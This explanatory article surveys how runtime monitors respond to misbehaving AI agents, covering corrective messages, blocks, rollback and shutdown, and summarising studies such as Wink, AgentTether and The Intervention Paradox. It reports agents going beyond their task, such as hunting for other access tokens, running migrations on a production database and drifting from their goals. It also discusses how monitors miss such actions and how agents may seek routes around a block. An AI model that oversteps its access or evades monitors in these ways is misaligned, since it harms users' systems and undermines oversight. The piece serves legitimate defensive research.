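# Soft corrections and hard overrides: how a runtime monitor should intervene when an AI model goes wrong

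## What can a monitor do when a model goes wrong?

A runtime monitor is a program or a second AI model that watches a model's outputs and actions while the model runs and can respond to them. Developers attach monitors to chat assistants and to agents, which are language models that work in a loop, calling tools (a command line, a file editor, a web browser) and reading the results. When a monitor flags something, the possible responses range from the mildest, writing a line in a log file, to the most forceful, shutting down the model's work.

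The responses differ mainly in who controls what happens next. A soft intervention leaves the next decision to the model or the user, who may ignore the intervention, while a hard one takes effect whatever they decide. Hard interventions protect against a model that disregards advice, but they do more harm when the monitor flags acceptable behaviour. Every monitor in practical use produces some of these false positives.

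### The agent loop and where a monitor fits in

An agent's run begins with a request from a user and standing instructions from a developer. The model reads this text, called its context, and produces an output, which may be a tool call (a structured request to run a command or change a file). Ordinary software around the model executes the call and adds the result to the context. The model reads the longer context, produces its next output, and the cycle repeats until it gives a final answer. A session is one continuous run or conversation, together with everything the model has read in it.

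Because the context carries everything forward, a wrong assumption from the third step is still there at the thirtieth. This is one way that drift, a gradual departure from the task, the instructions or the intended character, can build up over a session. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to redirect it. Those instructions also stay in the context, which makes prompt injection a lasting problem.

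The model can affect files and networks only through the software that executes its tool calls, so that software is the natural place for a monitor. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, lets developers attach their own checks at fixed points, which Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists. A check that runs before a tool call can block it. Other checks run after a call succeeds, once per turn of the conversation, or when a session starts or ends.

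Only a check made before an action can prevent it, but checking first delays every step. A check made afterwards can use the result, which may reveal more than the command did, but by then the action has taken effect. A monitor can also read the session record while the agent works, without delaying it. This suits slow drift, which no single action reveals, though the agent may have taken several more steps by the time the monitor flags a problem. A monitor can check a chat assistant at the same three points, with replies in place of tool calls.

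### A coding agent that strays

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix one failing test. The agent reads the test and edits the function it covers, but the test still fails. The agent then starts editing files that seem unrelated to the test, including a logging helper and some build settings. The test turns out to need a database. The agent has come across the password to the company's production database, which customers depend on, and it prepares a command that uses the password.

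This can happen without anyone attacking the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's internal log that come close. In one, an agent met an authentication error partway through a task and began to search environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. In another, an agent attempted migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database. Anthropic attributes such cases to overeagerness, meaning that the agent was working on the user's problem but took more initiative than the user intended. Other possible causes it lists include honest mistakes about what an action will affect, prompt injection, and a model that pursues a goal of its own.

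Anthropic's design blocks the action whichever of the four causes is behind it. That makes sense for the action itself, since a deleted database is gone whatever the cause, but the cause matters more for the rest of the session. An agent that made an honest mistake may need only a missing fact, while one with planted instructions in its context will keep reading them after the block.

Version control, the software that keeps earlier copies of a project's files, makes the stray edits in the example easy to reverse, but nothing comparable exists for a command that has run against live customer data. Auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which a classifier replaces most permission prompts, makes a similar distinction. It lets file reads and edits inside the project through unchecked and sends shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project to the classifier. Under those rules, the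 stray edits and the reading of the password would pass unchecked, and the database command would be the first step the classifier checked.

### The responses in order of force

| Response | Who makes the next decision | What can be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The agent, which receives no signal | Nothing directly; the record helps a person with repairs |
| Corrective message | The agent, with extra text in its context | Earlier steps, if the agent chooses to reverse them |
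| Verification request | Whoever does the checking | The pending action, if the software holds it until the answer comes |
| Block with feedback | The monitor for one action, the agent for everything after it | The blocked action never happens; earlier steps stand |
| Rollback | The agent, from an earlier state | Whatever a saved copy covers |
| Handover | Another model or a person | Earlier steps, if the new decision-maker can reverse them |
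| Reset | The agent, from a clean context | The influence of the old context; changed files stay changed |
| Isolation | The person who investigates | The isolation itself; effects already outside the session stand |
| Stop | The person responsible for the task | Nothing; someone can start a new run |

Logging does not change the run. The developer in the example would learn from the log, perhaps the next morning, that the agent had opened the production database.

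A corrective message, or realignment prompt, is text that a monitor adds to the context to bring the model back to its task, rules or character. For the agent making stray edits, the message might remind it that its task is to fix one failing test and tell it to revert its changes elsewhere. Auto mode uses such a message against prompt injection. A separate probe scans each tool result before it enters the context, and if the content looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning to treat it as suspect and keep to what the user asked for. How often agents act on such messages has to be measured. Relying on one carries little risk for the stray edits, because they can be reversed, but it is poor protection for the database.

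A verification request is a demand that the model, a second reviewer or a person check something before work continues. How strongly it constrains the agent depends on who answers. An agent asked whether the build settings have anything to do with the test can answer yes and continue, but it can't proceed if the software holds the database command until the developer approves it. People are an imperfect safeguard too. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts and over time stop paying close attention to what they approve. The high acceptance rate means that a dangerous request arrives in a long run of routine ones, though it does not prove carelessness by itself, since most of the requests may well have been harmless.

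In a block with feedback, the monitor refuses one action, tells the model why and lets the run continue. In Claude Code, a developer's check can return a denial with a reason; the program then blocks the call and passes the reason to the model. The block is a hard override of that action, so the database command does not execute whatever the model produces next, but the feedback is only a soft correction to the rest of the run. The agent may ask the developer for a test database, write a stand-in for one, or look for another route to the production data. Auto mode therefore attaches to each denial an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block.

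The harsher alternative is an abort, which ends the run as soon as the monitor flags anything. Anthropic argues against it because of false positives. Among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the benign ones. If such errors were independent, a run with 200 checked calls would have about a 55% chance of at least one, and an abort rule would end each of those runs unnecessarily. With feedback, the model usually only has to retry once after such an error.

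Rollback undoes recent steps and lets the model try again from an earlier state. In the example, the monitor could restore the files to their condition just before the stray edits began. The designer also has to decide whether to restore the context, because if only the files are restored, the model still reads a history of changes that no longer exist. Rollback can restore only what was saved, so it cannot undo a sent email or a query that has already run on someone else's server.

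In a handover, another model or a person takes over the decisions. Auto mode stops the model and hands control to the user after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is present, as in an automated script, it terminates the process. Whoever takes over starts from the work as the model left it, so the developer in the example would receive a half-edited project and the record of what the agent had tried.

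A reset discards the context and starts with a clean one. This removes a planted instruction or a mistaken assumption, along with everything useful the agent had learned. It leaves the files unchanged, so a fresh agent in the example would find unexplained edits in the project. It would also eventually encounter the same missing database and the same password, so after a reset alone, it might make the same mistake again.

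Isolation cuts a session off from tools, networks, credentials or other agents while keeping its record. The agent could no longer use the password, but an investigator could still read what led it to try. Stopping ends the session. It is the simplest response to build and the surest way to prevent further actions, but it can cause damage if it interrupts a task partway, such as a database migration that has changed only some of the tables.

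A more forceful response does not always prevent more harm. Blocking the database command before it runs protects all the data, while stopping the whole session a minute later does not recover what the command has already destroyed.

Experimenters need to measure how often an intervention helps and how often it does harm. The recovery rate is the share of runs that would have failed but succeed because of the intervention, and the disruption rate is the share that would have succeeded but fail because of it. If a message sends the agent back to the failing test and the agent then fixes it, that run counts as a recovery. But if the build settings really were causing the failure, and the edit that looked like drift was the repair, a message that persuaded the agent to undo it would cause a disruption. To estimate either rate, experimenters have to know how the run would have ended without the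 monitor, so in practice they run the same tasks with and without it.

### What a monitor can guarantee

Computer scientists studied monitors of this kind long before language models. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only observe a program's steps and terminate the program when it is about to break a rule. He modeled such a monitor as a security automaton, which has a set of states and receives each step as input before the program takes it. If the automaton has a transition for that step from its current state, the program takes the step and the automaton updates its state. Otherwise, the monitor terminates the program.

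Schneider's first example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The automaton needs two states. The first allows every step, but reading a file moves the automaton to the second, which has no transition for sending. A rule with the same structure could forbid any command that opens a network connection once the coding agent has read a production credential.

The central result is that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that a specific bad event breaks. Formally, if an execution σ violates the rule, then for some i, every execution that starts with the first i steps of σ also violates it. "The agent never connects to the production database" is a rule of this type. "The agent eventually fixes the test" is not, because the agent could always fix it later. A monitor that can only halt the agent can therefore keep it away from the database but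 can't make it fix the test. Schneider also pointed out that forbidding more than necessary never breaks an enforceable rule, though it may have serious drawbacks. In the extreme case, a monitor that forbids every run satisfies the rule but prevents the agent from doing any work.

A monitor cannot enforce some safety properties because it lacks the necessary control. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can halt a program, but it cannot stop time from passing. Basin et al. (2012) refined his setting by separating actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and Khoury and Hallé (2015), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, generalised this division into a graded scale of control. Checking before an action differs from checking after it for the same reason, since the monitor controls the database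 command only while it is pending and can merely observe it afterwards.

Later theory let monitors do more than terminate a program. An edit automaton can also suppress a single action while the program continues, or insert actions that the program never produced. Today's coding agents have close equivalents. Blocking an action suppresses it, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization*, a check that runs before a tool call can also modify the call's inputs, so a developer could use one to replace the address of a production database with that of a test database.

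In this framework a corrective message enforces nothing, because the agent can still take every action it could take before. The message can at most make some actions less likely. Schneider considered a stronger mechanism, close to a block with feedback, in which the monitor notifies the program that it has attempted a forbidden step and the program substitutes another. He concluded that adding this option would not enlarge the set of enforceable rules, and that making it compulsory would shrink the set "with no apparent gain". This is fair for conventional software, which can use an explanation only if a programmer has foreseen it. But a language model can read the reason for a refusal and try something else. The gain is that it can still complete work after a block, although the guarantee is no stronger than before.

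The guarantee also depends on the monitor recognising the forbidden step. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that a rule has to cover them all. An agent with a command line has even more ways, because it can write a script and run it. Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge what such a script would do, not just how the command reads. Even so, the classifier let through 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action.

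### What organisations do at present

Automatic blocking is becoming common in coding tools. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces the switch for the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, and enterprise customers can opt in.

Automatic blocking seems to be rare across organisations in general. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026 and asked what happens when an agent exceeds its scope. Of the respondents, 38% said that a human must approve the action, 24% said that it must be logged, and 11% said that they block it automatically. The published figures don't account for the other 27%. Token Security, which paid for the survey and helped to write the questionnaire, sells security products for agents and so had an interest in alarming answers. The respondents were also describing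 their own policies, and nobody checked their answers against actual events.

The 38% may not always get to approve an action in time. The survey report, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), describes monitoring as largely periodic (59%), and Simko's *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (2026), written for Token Security, puts real-time continuous monitoring at 16%. A person can approve an out-of-scope action only if some control catches it before it runs. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* explains that this is difficult when the agent works under a real employee's login, because security tools register an authorised user doing an authorised task.

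Other surveys suggest that agents often exceed their scope. *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), a separate Cloud Security Alliance study commissioned by the agent-security vendor Zenity, reports that 53% of organisations had agents exceed their intended permissions, while only 8% said that this never happened. In a survey covered in SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*, 65% of enterprises had seen an agent act outside its scope, and 32% could detect and contain such an action automatically within minutes. Containing an action within minutes is a different ability from blocking it beforehand, so the 32% does not contradict the 11%. In the running example, a few minutes would be soon enough to contain the stray edits but probably too late for the database.

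## Do corrective messages bring an agent back to its task?

A corrective message takes the least effort of any response that tries to change a run, since the monitor writes a few lines of text and the agent carries on working. Meta, the company behind Facebook, has tried such messages on a large scale with its own developers. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads the work of Meta's coding agents and messages any that seem to be going wrong. Around nine in ten agents stopped the flagged behaviour after a single message. However, the benefit was only a few percent when compared with agents that received no message, probably in large part because many agents would have recovered anyway.

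### How Wink works

The team first reviewed hundreds of runs that users had marked with a "dislike" and sorted the problems into three groups. In specification drift, the agent ignores the user's instructions or makes changes nobody asked for. Reasoning problems are mostly loops, in which the agent repeats the same call or edit without making progress. In tool-call failures, the agent keeps sending wrong arguments or calling tools that do not exist.

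A language-model classifier then searched about 42,800 runs from five weeks of ordinary use and found at least one of these problems in 29.2% of them. Ignored instructions were the most common (16.0% of runs), followed by tool-call failures (14.0%), unrequested changes (6.6%) and loops (5.2%). These figures are estimates, because the team required only 80% precision from its classifiers, so up to one flag in five could be wrong. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 ignored instructions in fewer runs than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.2% against 18.7%) but got into loops in more (3.6% against 2.2%).

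Wink handles a live run in four steps:

1. At a fixed interval, which was every five steps in one of the experiments, the software sends the record of the run to an observer model. The record includes the user's messages, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results.
2. The agent keeps working while the observer reads.
3. If the observer finds one of the listed misbehaviours, it names it, explains the finding and writes guidance, which is a short list of things to do and to avoid.
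4. After each action by the agent, the software checks whether the observer has answered. Any guidance goes into the agent's context with a label that marks it as a system reminder. The user does not see it.

In one case, a user asked an agent to run a particular code-review tool in its thorough mode, but the agent began collecting and reading the changes by hand. The observer flagged the deviation and supplied the right tool call. The agent acknowledged the message, ran the tool and finished the task.

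Since the agent never waits for the observer, Wink adds no delay, but it can't prevent an action either.

### Recovery with and without a message

Nanda and colleagues collected 10,554 runs in which Wink had intervened. A judge model read each run up to Wink's message and for 15 steps after it. It counted the agent as recovered if the flagged misbehaviour had stopped and the agent was making clear progress. By this measure, the agent recovered in 90.9% of the 5,194 runs with one message and 79.1% of the 5,360 runs with several. Loops had the highest recovery rate of any problem in runs with one message (94.3%) and the lowest in runs with several (73.8%).

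These figures probably overstate how well the messages work. The team checked the judge by hand on only tens of runs and found a precision of 85.7%. If that held throughout, about 78% of the single-message runs were genuine recoveries, plus any recoveries the judge missed. The grouping also raised the single-message group's recovery rate, because when a misbehaviour continued, the observer would often have flagged it again, which moved the run into the group with several messages. And an agent counts as recovered once it stops the flagged behaviour, even if it fails the task. For example, an agent might stop rereading the same file but still write the wrong fix.

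Two further experiments had control groups. In the first, the observer checked a random subset of live runs but sent no guidance. It flagged misbehaviour in 18.6% of 3,864 checks on these runs, compared with 15.1% of 4,168 checks on runs where it sent guidance. The difference is statistically significant by the team's test, but that test treats checks on the same run as independent, which overstates the certainty.

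The second was an A/B test, which split all live traffic in half for 15 days. With Wink switched on, the share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. Sessions used 5.3% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and engineers had to step in 4.2% less often. Running time fell 4.3%, but that change was not statistically significant. The published results do not cover whether the finished code was better.

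A recovery rate of 90% is compatible with differences this small. Suppose the observer catches 100 agents in a loop and 90 get out after a message. If 80 would have got out by themselves, only ten got out because of the messages. Nanda and colleagues give no recovery rate for flagged runs that received no message, so the number of unaided recoveries is unknown. They did notice that some agents had already recovered by the time late guidance arrived.

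Dilution also explains part of the gap. The A/B averages include all the sessions in which the observer found nothing to correct, so they can understate the benefit in the runs that needed help. In the other experiment, the first flag in every run came before any message could have had an effect, so even perfect guidance could not have brought the rate to zero. The controlled figures are still the better guide to what a company gains by installing such a monitor, and they show a saving in cost and supervision.

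A similar gap appeared in an experiment that did test the finished code. In *OPRD*, Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026) sent reminders to Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model working as a coding agent. After a detected error, the model corrected or avoided it in 45.8% of cases. Yet on three standard sets of programming tasks, reminders of all types together raised the share solved only from 36.6% to 39.2%. Presumably many of the corrected errors would not have made the attempt fail, or were not the only errors in it.

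### Why messages fail

Four members of the Wink team read a sample of runs and labelled the reasons for failure. In 37% of the runs that did not recover, the agent ignored the message, and in 22% it ended the task too early. Faults in the editor or the tools accounted for 19%, and difficult merge conflicts (clashes between two sets of changes to the same code) for 11%. In the remaining 11%, the agent misjudged its own state. Better messages might help when the agent ignores the message or ends the task too early, but they would not fix faults in the editor or the tools.

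Whether an agent follows a message depends partly on its training. When Luo and colleagues trained their model on successful coding runs, the share of reminders it followed rose only slightly, to 49.3%. Training on a further 2,000 examples of following reminders raised it to 77.1%. Reminders also became more useful, increasing the share of tasks solved by 4.9 percentage points. Someone who attaches a monitor to another company's model can't retrain it, so they have to measure how often it follows messages.

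Agents also stop following messages they followed at first. In *AgentTether*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this with τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and banking. Their system examines a failed run, identifies the decision that caused the failure and places a correction at the start of the next attempt. They extracted the concrete directives from each correction, such as a ban on a certain tool, and followed 173 new attempts until the first violation. Just after the message, 99% of the runs were still compliant. By the fifth tool call 71% were, and by the thirteenth, or the eighth in banking, fewer than half were. The measure is strict because a run counts as lost after one breach even if the agent then returns to the instructions, although a single breach can do harm if it is a wrong payment.

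AgentTether therefore also watches the new attempt and sends further messages when the agent departs from the correction. The agent, Qwen3.7-max, had failed 123 of 261 tasks, and each method had up to three further attempts at those:

| What the agent received | Failed tasks repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing, just another attempt | 43.1% |
| The evaluator's verdict on the failed run | 39.0% |
| The agent's own reflection on its failure | 44.7% |
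| AgentTether's diagnosis at the start | 60.2% |
| The diagnosis and messages during the run | 69.1% |

The first row supports the explanation of Wink's results, because over two-fifths of the failed tasks succeeded when retried without advice. The gain over plain retries, 26 points, is far larger than any gain in Meta's experiments. One likely reason is that every task in the comparison had already failed once, so successful runs did not dilute the effect. AgentTether could also analyze the complete failed run before advising on the next one, whereas Wink has to assess a run still in progress. The benchmark also showed that the first run had failed, and a monitor in ordinary use often lacks that information.

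The messages sent during the run helped mainly in banking, the domain with the longest tasks and strictest rules. There they fixed 13 tasks that the initial diagnosis alone had not, but lost three that it had fixed. In air travel they fixed two and lost two. On the banking tasks, the messages added 4.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 12.1 for Qwen3.7-max, a difference Zhao and colleagues attribute to GPT-5.4 drifting less from the initial guidance.

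### Deciding when to send a message

AgentTether limits its messages during a run with three rules. First, it sends a correction only when there is a specific signal, such as a repeated identical call or a missing required step, and the diagnosis or the record of earlier repairs supports the correction. For high-risk actions that seem to depart from the task, a second model must also agree. Second, it leaves a gap between messages and removes duplicates. For example, it sends reminders about forgotten steps only after the agent has taken five steps, and it sends at most three in a run. Third, it uses the least disruptive form. It usually appends a note to a tool result, and it inserts a separate message, formatted as if from the user, only when the agent is about to give a misguided reply or finish too soon. The messages stop once the agent has made all the expected corrections.

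Governor, the monitor in Deng's *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026), uses less compute and does not need a second model. It labels each step of a run as exploring (X), executing (E), planning (P) or verifying (V), so that a run becomes a string such as X-X-E-V, and then applies simple rules to patterns in the string. After 12 explorations in a row, Governor tells the agent to stop and try a completely different approach. After three executions with no verification, it tells the agent to check its work. Each warning adds 50 to 100 tokens. Because Governor uses only the kind of step and not the content, it cannot detect whether the 12 files an agent has read were the right ones.

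Deng switched off one of the original rules, which was meant to end long runs on the assumption that an agent still working after 12 steps was probably failing. In the records, runs of more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for all runs. This is partly because runs that fail early never reach 15 steps. Even so, the rule acted only on runs that were already long, and nearly all of those succeeded.

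Long runs can be a bad sign in other agents. Deng also analysed 2,000 public runs of SWE-agent, a different coding agent, on software-repair tasks. The unsuccessful runs averaged 30.1 steps and the successful ones 16.0. A threshold that works for one agent may be harmful for another, so each agent's threshold needs to be set from its own records.

After Deng installed Governor, the success rate rose from 88.1% of 101 runs to 94.3% of 246, and average token use fell by 44%. This is weaker evidence than Meta's, because he compared two periods instead of assigning runs at random. He acknowledges that the tasks or the user's habits may have changed in between. There were also few failures, 12 before and 14 after, and the improvement in success rate is only borderline significant. The paper's figures for run length are also inconsistent, with an average of 8.7 steps for all the runs but 22.2 for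 those before the change and 14.0 for those after it.

Deng also reports that runs with warnings succeeded more often (96.4%) than runs without any in the same period (86.8%). This difference is weak evidence that the warnings helped, since a run has to last several steps before it can trigger one.

### Reminders against goal drift

Wink and Governor react to visible mistakes, but an agent can drift towards a different goal without making one. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested this in a simulated trading firm. Agents received a goal, such as maximising profit, and then faced pressure to pursue a competing one. All the agents drifted to some extent, but they drifted less when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) included a sentence beginning "Remember: your one and only goal". Such a reminder is easy to deliver, but because it is written in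 advance, it can't be adapted to anything that happens later.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. All except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the goal for 30 steps under pressure, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. Some models identified the right goal but still failed to pursue it. In one variant, they put new money into the right shares but did not sell the wrong ones they already held.

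A message that only restated the goal would have given these models no new information. They needed to undo earlier decisions, and even a direct instruction did not always get them to do so. The researchers compared two system prompts, one of which stated that the agent must use its entire budget, including the shares it already held. With this explicit prompt, GPT-5-mini began to pursue the goal consistently, but most other models improved slightly or not at all. The experiment also suggests that a correction works best early, before the context contains a long record of drift.

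Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, inserted reminders partway through a conversation. They had small and medium-sized open models play customers with a fixed goal and restated that goal at the fourth and seventh turns. To track drift, they compared each model's predictions for the next word with those of GPT-4.1, which also had the original goal. They described the divergence *D* at turn *t* with a simple equation:

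*D*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ + *g*(*D*ₜ) + *η*ₜ − *δ*ₜ

Here *g* is the systematic tendency to drift or recover, *η* is random variation and *δ* is the effect of a reminder. High divergence tended to fall again by itself, so drift levelled off even without reminders, but it settled at a lower level with them. For the smallest Llama model, the estimated level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 with reminders. Across the models, a judge's ratings of how well the replies fitted the goal rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points on a five-point scale.

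If the equation is right, a single reminder lowers *D* only temporarily, because *g* then brings the divergence back towards its old level. A lasting improvement therefore takes repeated reminders. This fits the decline in compliance that Zhao and colleagues measured. The evidence is limited because the conversations lasted only about ten turns, and the measure also picks up differences in wording between a model and GPT-4.1 even when the model has not drifted.

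*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), which describes the coding agent OpenDev, reports that in practice standing instructions reliably lost influence in sessions of more than 15 tool calls. An agent told to run the tests after every edit did so at first, then silently stopped. The newer models in the trading simulation held their goal for twice as many steps, so how quickly instructions fade probably depends on the model and on how much other material is in the context.

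### What a good corrective message contains

An accurate and specific diagnosis seems to matter most. When Zhao and colleagues removed the component that had learned what normal runs look like and helped to locate the faulty decision, the share of repaired tasks fell from 69.1% to 46.3%, hardly better than plain retries. Knowing only that the run had failed did not help. OpenDev's developers also report that recovery improved substantially when they replaced a generic "try again" message with separate advice for six types of error, but they give no figures.

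The message should give the next step and, where necessary, what to undo. It should not specify more than the monitor can support. Luo and colleagues discarded reminders that were ambiguous, redundant or impossible to verify. AgentTether names the type of action and the rule it must satisfy, for example that a payment must come from an eligible savings account, but leaves the agent to find the exact values.

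The timing of a reminder also matters. Luo and colleagues compared reminders that applied only to the next decision with general ones that stayed in view throughout the run. The next-decision reminders usually helped more, and using both kinds worked best. However, the general reminders drew on the results of the final tests, which a monitor does not have during a run. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* likewise recommends placing a short reminder right before the decision it concerns.

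Systems differ in where they put the message in the context. OpenDev inserts reminders as user messages because its developers found that agents complied noticeably more often than with system messages, though they published no numbers. Governor uses the system message. AgentTether mostly appends its corrections to tool results. Prompt injections also arrive there, so an agent trained to distrust instructions in tool results may distrust the corrections too.

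A monitor should limit how often it repeats a reminder. Before OpenDev had a limit, some reminders fired at every step and the agent began responding to them in a loop. OpenDev now sends at most two reminders about unfinished tasks and three about an error, then lets the agent's decision stand.

The monitor could send the agent with the failing test a message like this: "Your task is to fix one failing test. It fails because it cannot reach a database. You have also edited the logging helper and the build settings, and nothing in the test output points to either. Undo those two edits, then set up a test database or ask the developer for one. Do not use the production password." The agent can check the claim about the test output before acting, which is useful because the monitor may have missed something.

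## When does a correction make things worse?

A corrective message can only help an agent that has gone wrong. An agent that was about to succeed may take the same message as evidence of a mistake and abandon a good approach. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects. The monitor predicted failure very well in advance tests, yet its interventions cut one agent's success rate by about 26 percentage points. On the same questions, two other agents lost between zero and two points at best. Interventions helped only on tasks where the agents nearly always failed, and the gain was small.

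### A critic that predicts failure

The monitor was a critic, a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters that reads a run in progress and estimates how likely it is to fail. Researchers at the AI company Writer trained it on 7,636 steps from earlier runs, each labelled with the run's final outcome. On new tasks its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it would rate a random step from a failing run as riskier than one from a successful run about 94% of the time.

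The software intervened whenever the critic estimated the chance of failure at above 60%. In the warning condition, it let the action go ahead and sent the agent a message saying that the action might lead to failure and asking it to reconsider. In the rollback condition, it undid the latest action and restored the environment. The agent had 15 actions per task, and the software could intervene up to three times.

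Vasudev and colleagues tested three agents, built on the models Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1, with and without the critic. The tests included 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several articles; 30 assistant tasks from GAIA, which involve web searches and other tools; and 202 household chores from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation.

### Recoveries against disruptions

Running every task both ways gives four possible outcomes. One set of HotPotQA runs with Qwen came out like this:

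| | Fails with the critic | Succeeds with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without it | 35 | 7 (recoveries) |
| Succeeds without it | 11 (disruptions) | 47 |

The failure rate *p* is the share of tasks that fail without the critic, here 42 of 100. The recovery rate *r* is 7 of those 42, or 0.17, and the disruption rate *d* is 11 of the other 58, or 0.19. The critic adds the recoveries and subtracts the disruptions, so

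change in success = *p*·*r* − (1 − *p*)·*d*

With these numbers the change is −0.04, a loss of four tasks. The change is positive when *p*·*r* > (1 − *p*)·*d*, and solving for *p* gives the condition

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*)

In this set of runs, corrections do more good than harm only if the agent fails more than 53% of the time, and Qwen failed only 42% of the time. For an agent that already succeeds at nine tasks in ten, the recovery rate would have to be more than nine times the disruption rate.

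Within a single set of runs, the condition only restates that recoveries outnumber disruptions, which the table already shows. It becomes a prediction only when someone measures *r* and *d* on some tasks and applies them to others.

Both rates depend on the monitor as well as the agent. The disruption rate is the share of good runs that the monitor interrupts, multiplied by the share of those interrupted runs that then fail. A developer can therefore reduce it by cutting false positives or by making the intervention less disruptive.

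### Losses on easier tasks, small gains on hard ones

The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed. Vasudev and colleagues ran each intervention with the critic's raw probabilities and again after calibration, which rescales the probabilities to correct overconfidence. The table reports the better of the two results, so it slightly overstates how well the interventions worked.

| Benchmark | Agent | No critic | Rollback | Warning |
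|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 36.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 27.8% | 31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 15.3% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 16.5% |

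On HotPotQA, the warning hurt performance more than the rollback for all three agents, even though an agent is free to ignore a warning. The gaps were only one to five points, however, and the experiment could not reliably detect differences below five points. In a later comparison, the order reversed for GLM. These results do not establish that warnings are worse than rollbacks, but they also do not support the idea that a warning is safer because it is softer. If warnings do more harm, one possible reason is that they leave the criticised action in the context, next to a statement that it was probably wrong, while a rollback removes the action, but nobody has tested this explanation.

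ALFWorld is the one benchmark where the critic helped, and there the researchers first ran a pilot with Qwen on 50 tasks. Qwen failed 89% of the time without the critic. The recovery rate was 0.12 and the disruption rate 0.56, which gives a threshold of 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. Since 89% is above that, the formula predicts a gain:

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 ≈ 0.045

The predicted gain from rollback is about 4.5 points. The measured gain in the pilot was 4.7 points, and the difference is only rounding, because the prediction and the measurement use the same runs.

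In the full run of 202 tasks, the warning produced the largest gain, 2.8 points, and rollback gained 2.1. The pilot correctly predicted a gain but overestimated its size. Qwen failed 94% of the full set, and with the pilot's rates the formula would have predicted a gain of about eight points.

The pilot's disruption rate was also a rough estimate, because the agent failed 89% of the time and left few successes to disrupt. The percentages are consistent with three runs of each task and 16 successes in total. The critic would then have disrupted nine of those successes and recovered 16 failures. If the intervention had no net effect, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would occur by chance in nearly a quarter of such pilots.

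The rates do not carry over to other tasks either. Qwen's disruption rate was 0.56 in the ALFWorld pilot and 0.19 in the HotPotQA runs above. A high failure rate is also not enough by itself for an intervention to help. When Qwen had to write a software patch in a single attempt, it failed 90% of the time, but neither intervention helped, presumably because there were no later steps in which to use the correction.

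### Where the harm came from

Vasudev and colleagues first checked whether they had set the critic's threshold badly. They varied it from 40% to 90% for Qwen on HotPotQA, and the best setting, 70%, still left the agent three points below its unaided score.

The next experiment triggered rollbacks at random moments, as often as the critic had. Qwen answered 49% of questions correctly, compared with 51% when the critic triggered the rollbacks and 57% with no intervention. The critic's timing therefore improved accuracy by about two points at most over random timing, which is surprising for a model with an AUROC of 0.94.

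False positives are probably the explanation. AUROC measures how well a critic ranks steps, and a critic can rank them well while placing many good runs above its threshold. In the 100 Qwen runs from the first table, the critic intervened at least three times on 78 tasks. Only 42 tasks failed without the critic, so it intervened at least three times on at least 36 of the 58 that would have succeeded. Some of the later flags may have been correct, if the first intervention had already sent the agent off course.

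The researchers also calculated what would happen if the critic intervened only in runs that were going to fail. Qwen would gain 7.7 points, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax 4.0. Because these gains are so small, Vasudev and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a secondary matter. Their conclusion is fair for the good a critic could do, but not for the harm. MiniMax would score 68% with this ideal critic, 30 points more than with the real one, so a critic with far fewer false positives would have prevented most of the damage.

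On HotPotQA, every disruption happened on a question that the unaided agent answered correctly at step 0 or step 1. One question asked which Cantonese slang term can mean "ghost man" and also refer to Westerners. Without the critic, Qwen immediately answered "gweilo", which was correct. After the critic intervened three times, Qwen began to reconsider and finally answered in Chinese characters, which counted as wrong.

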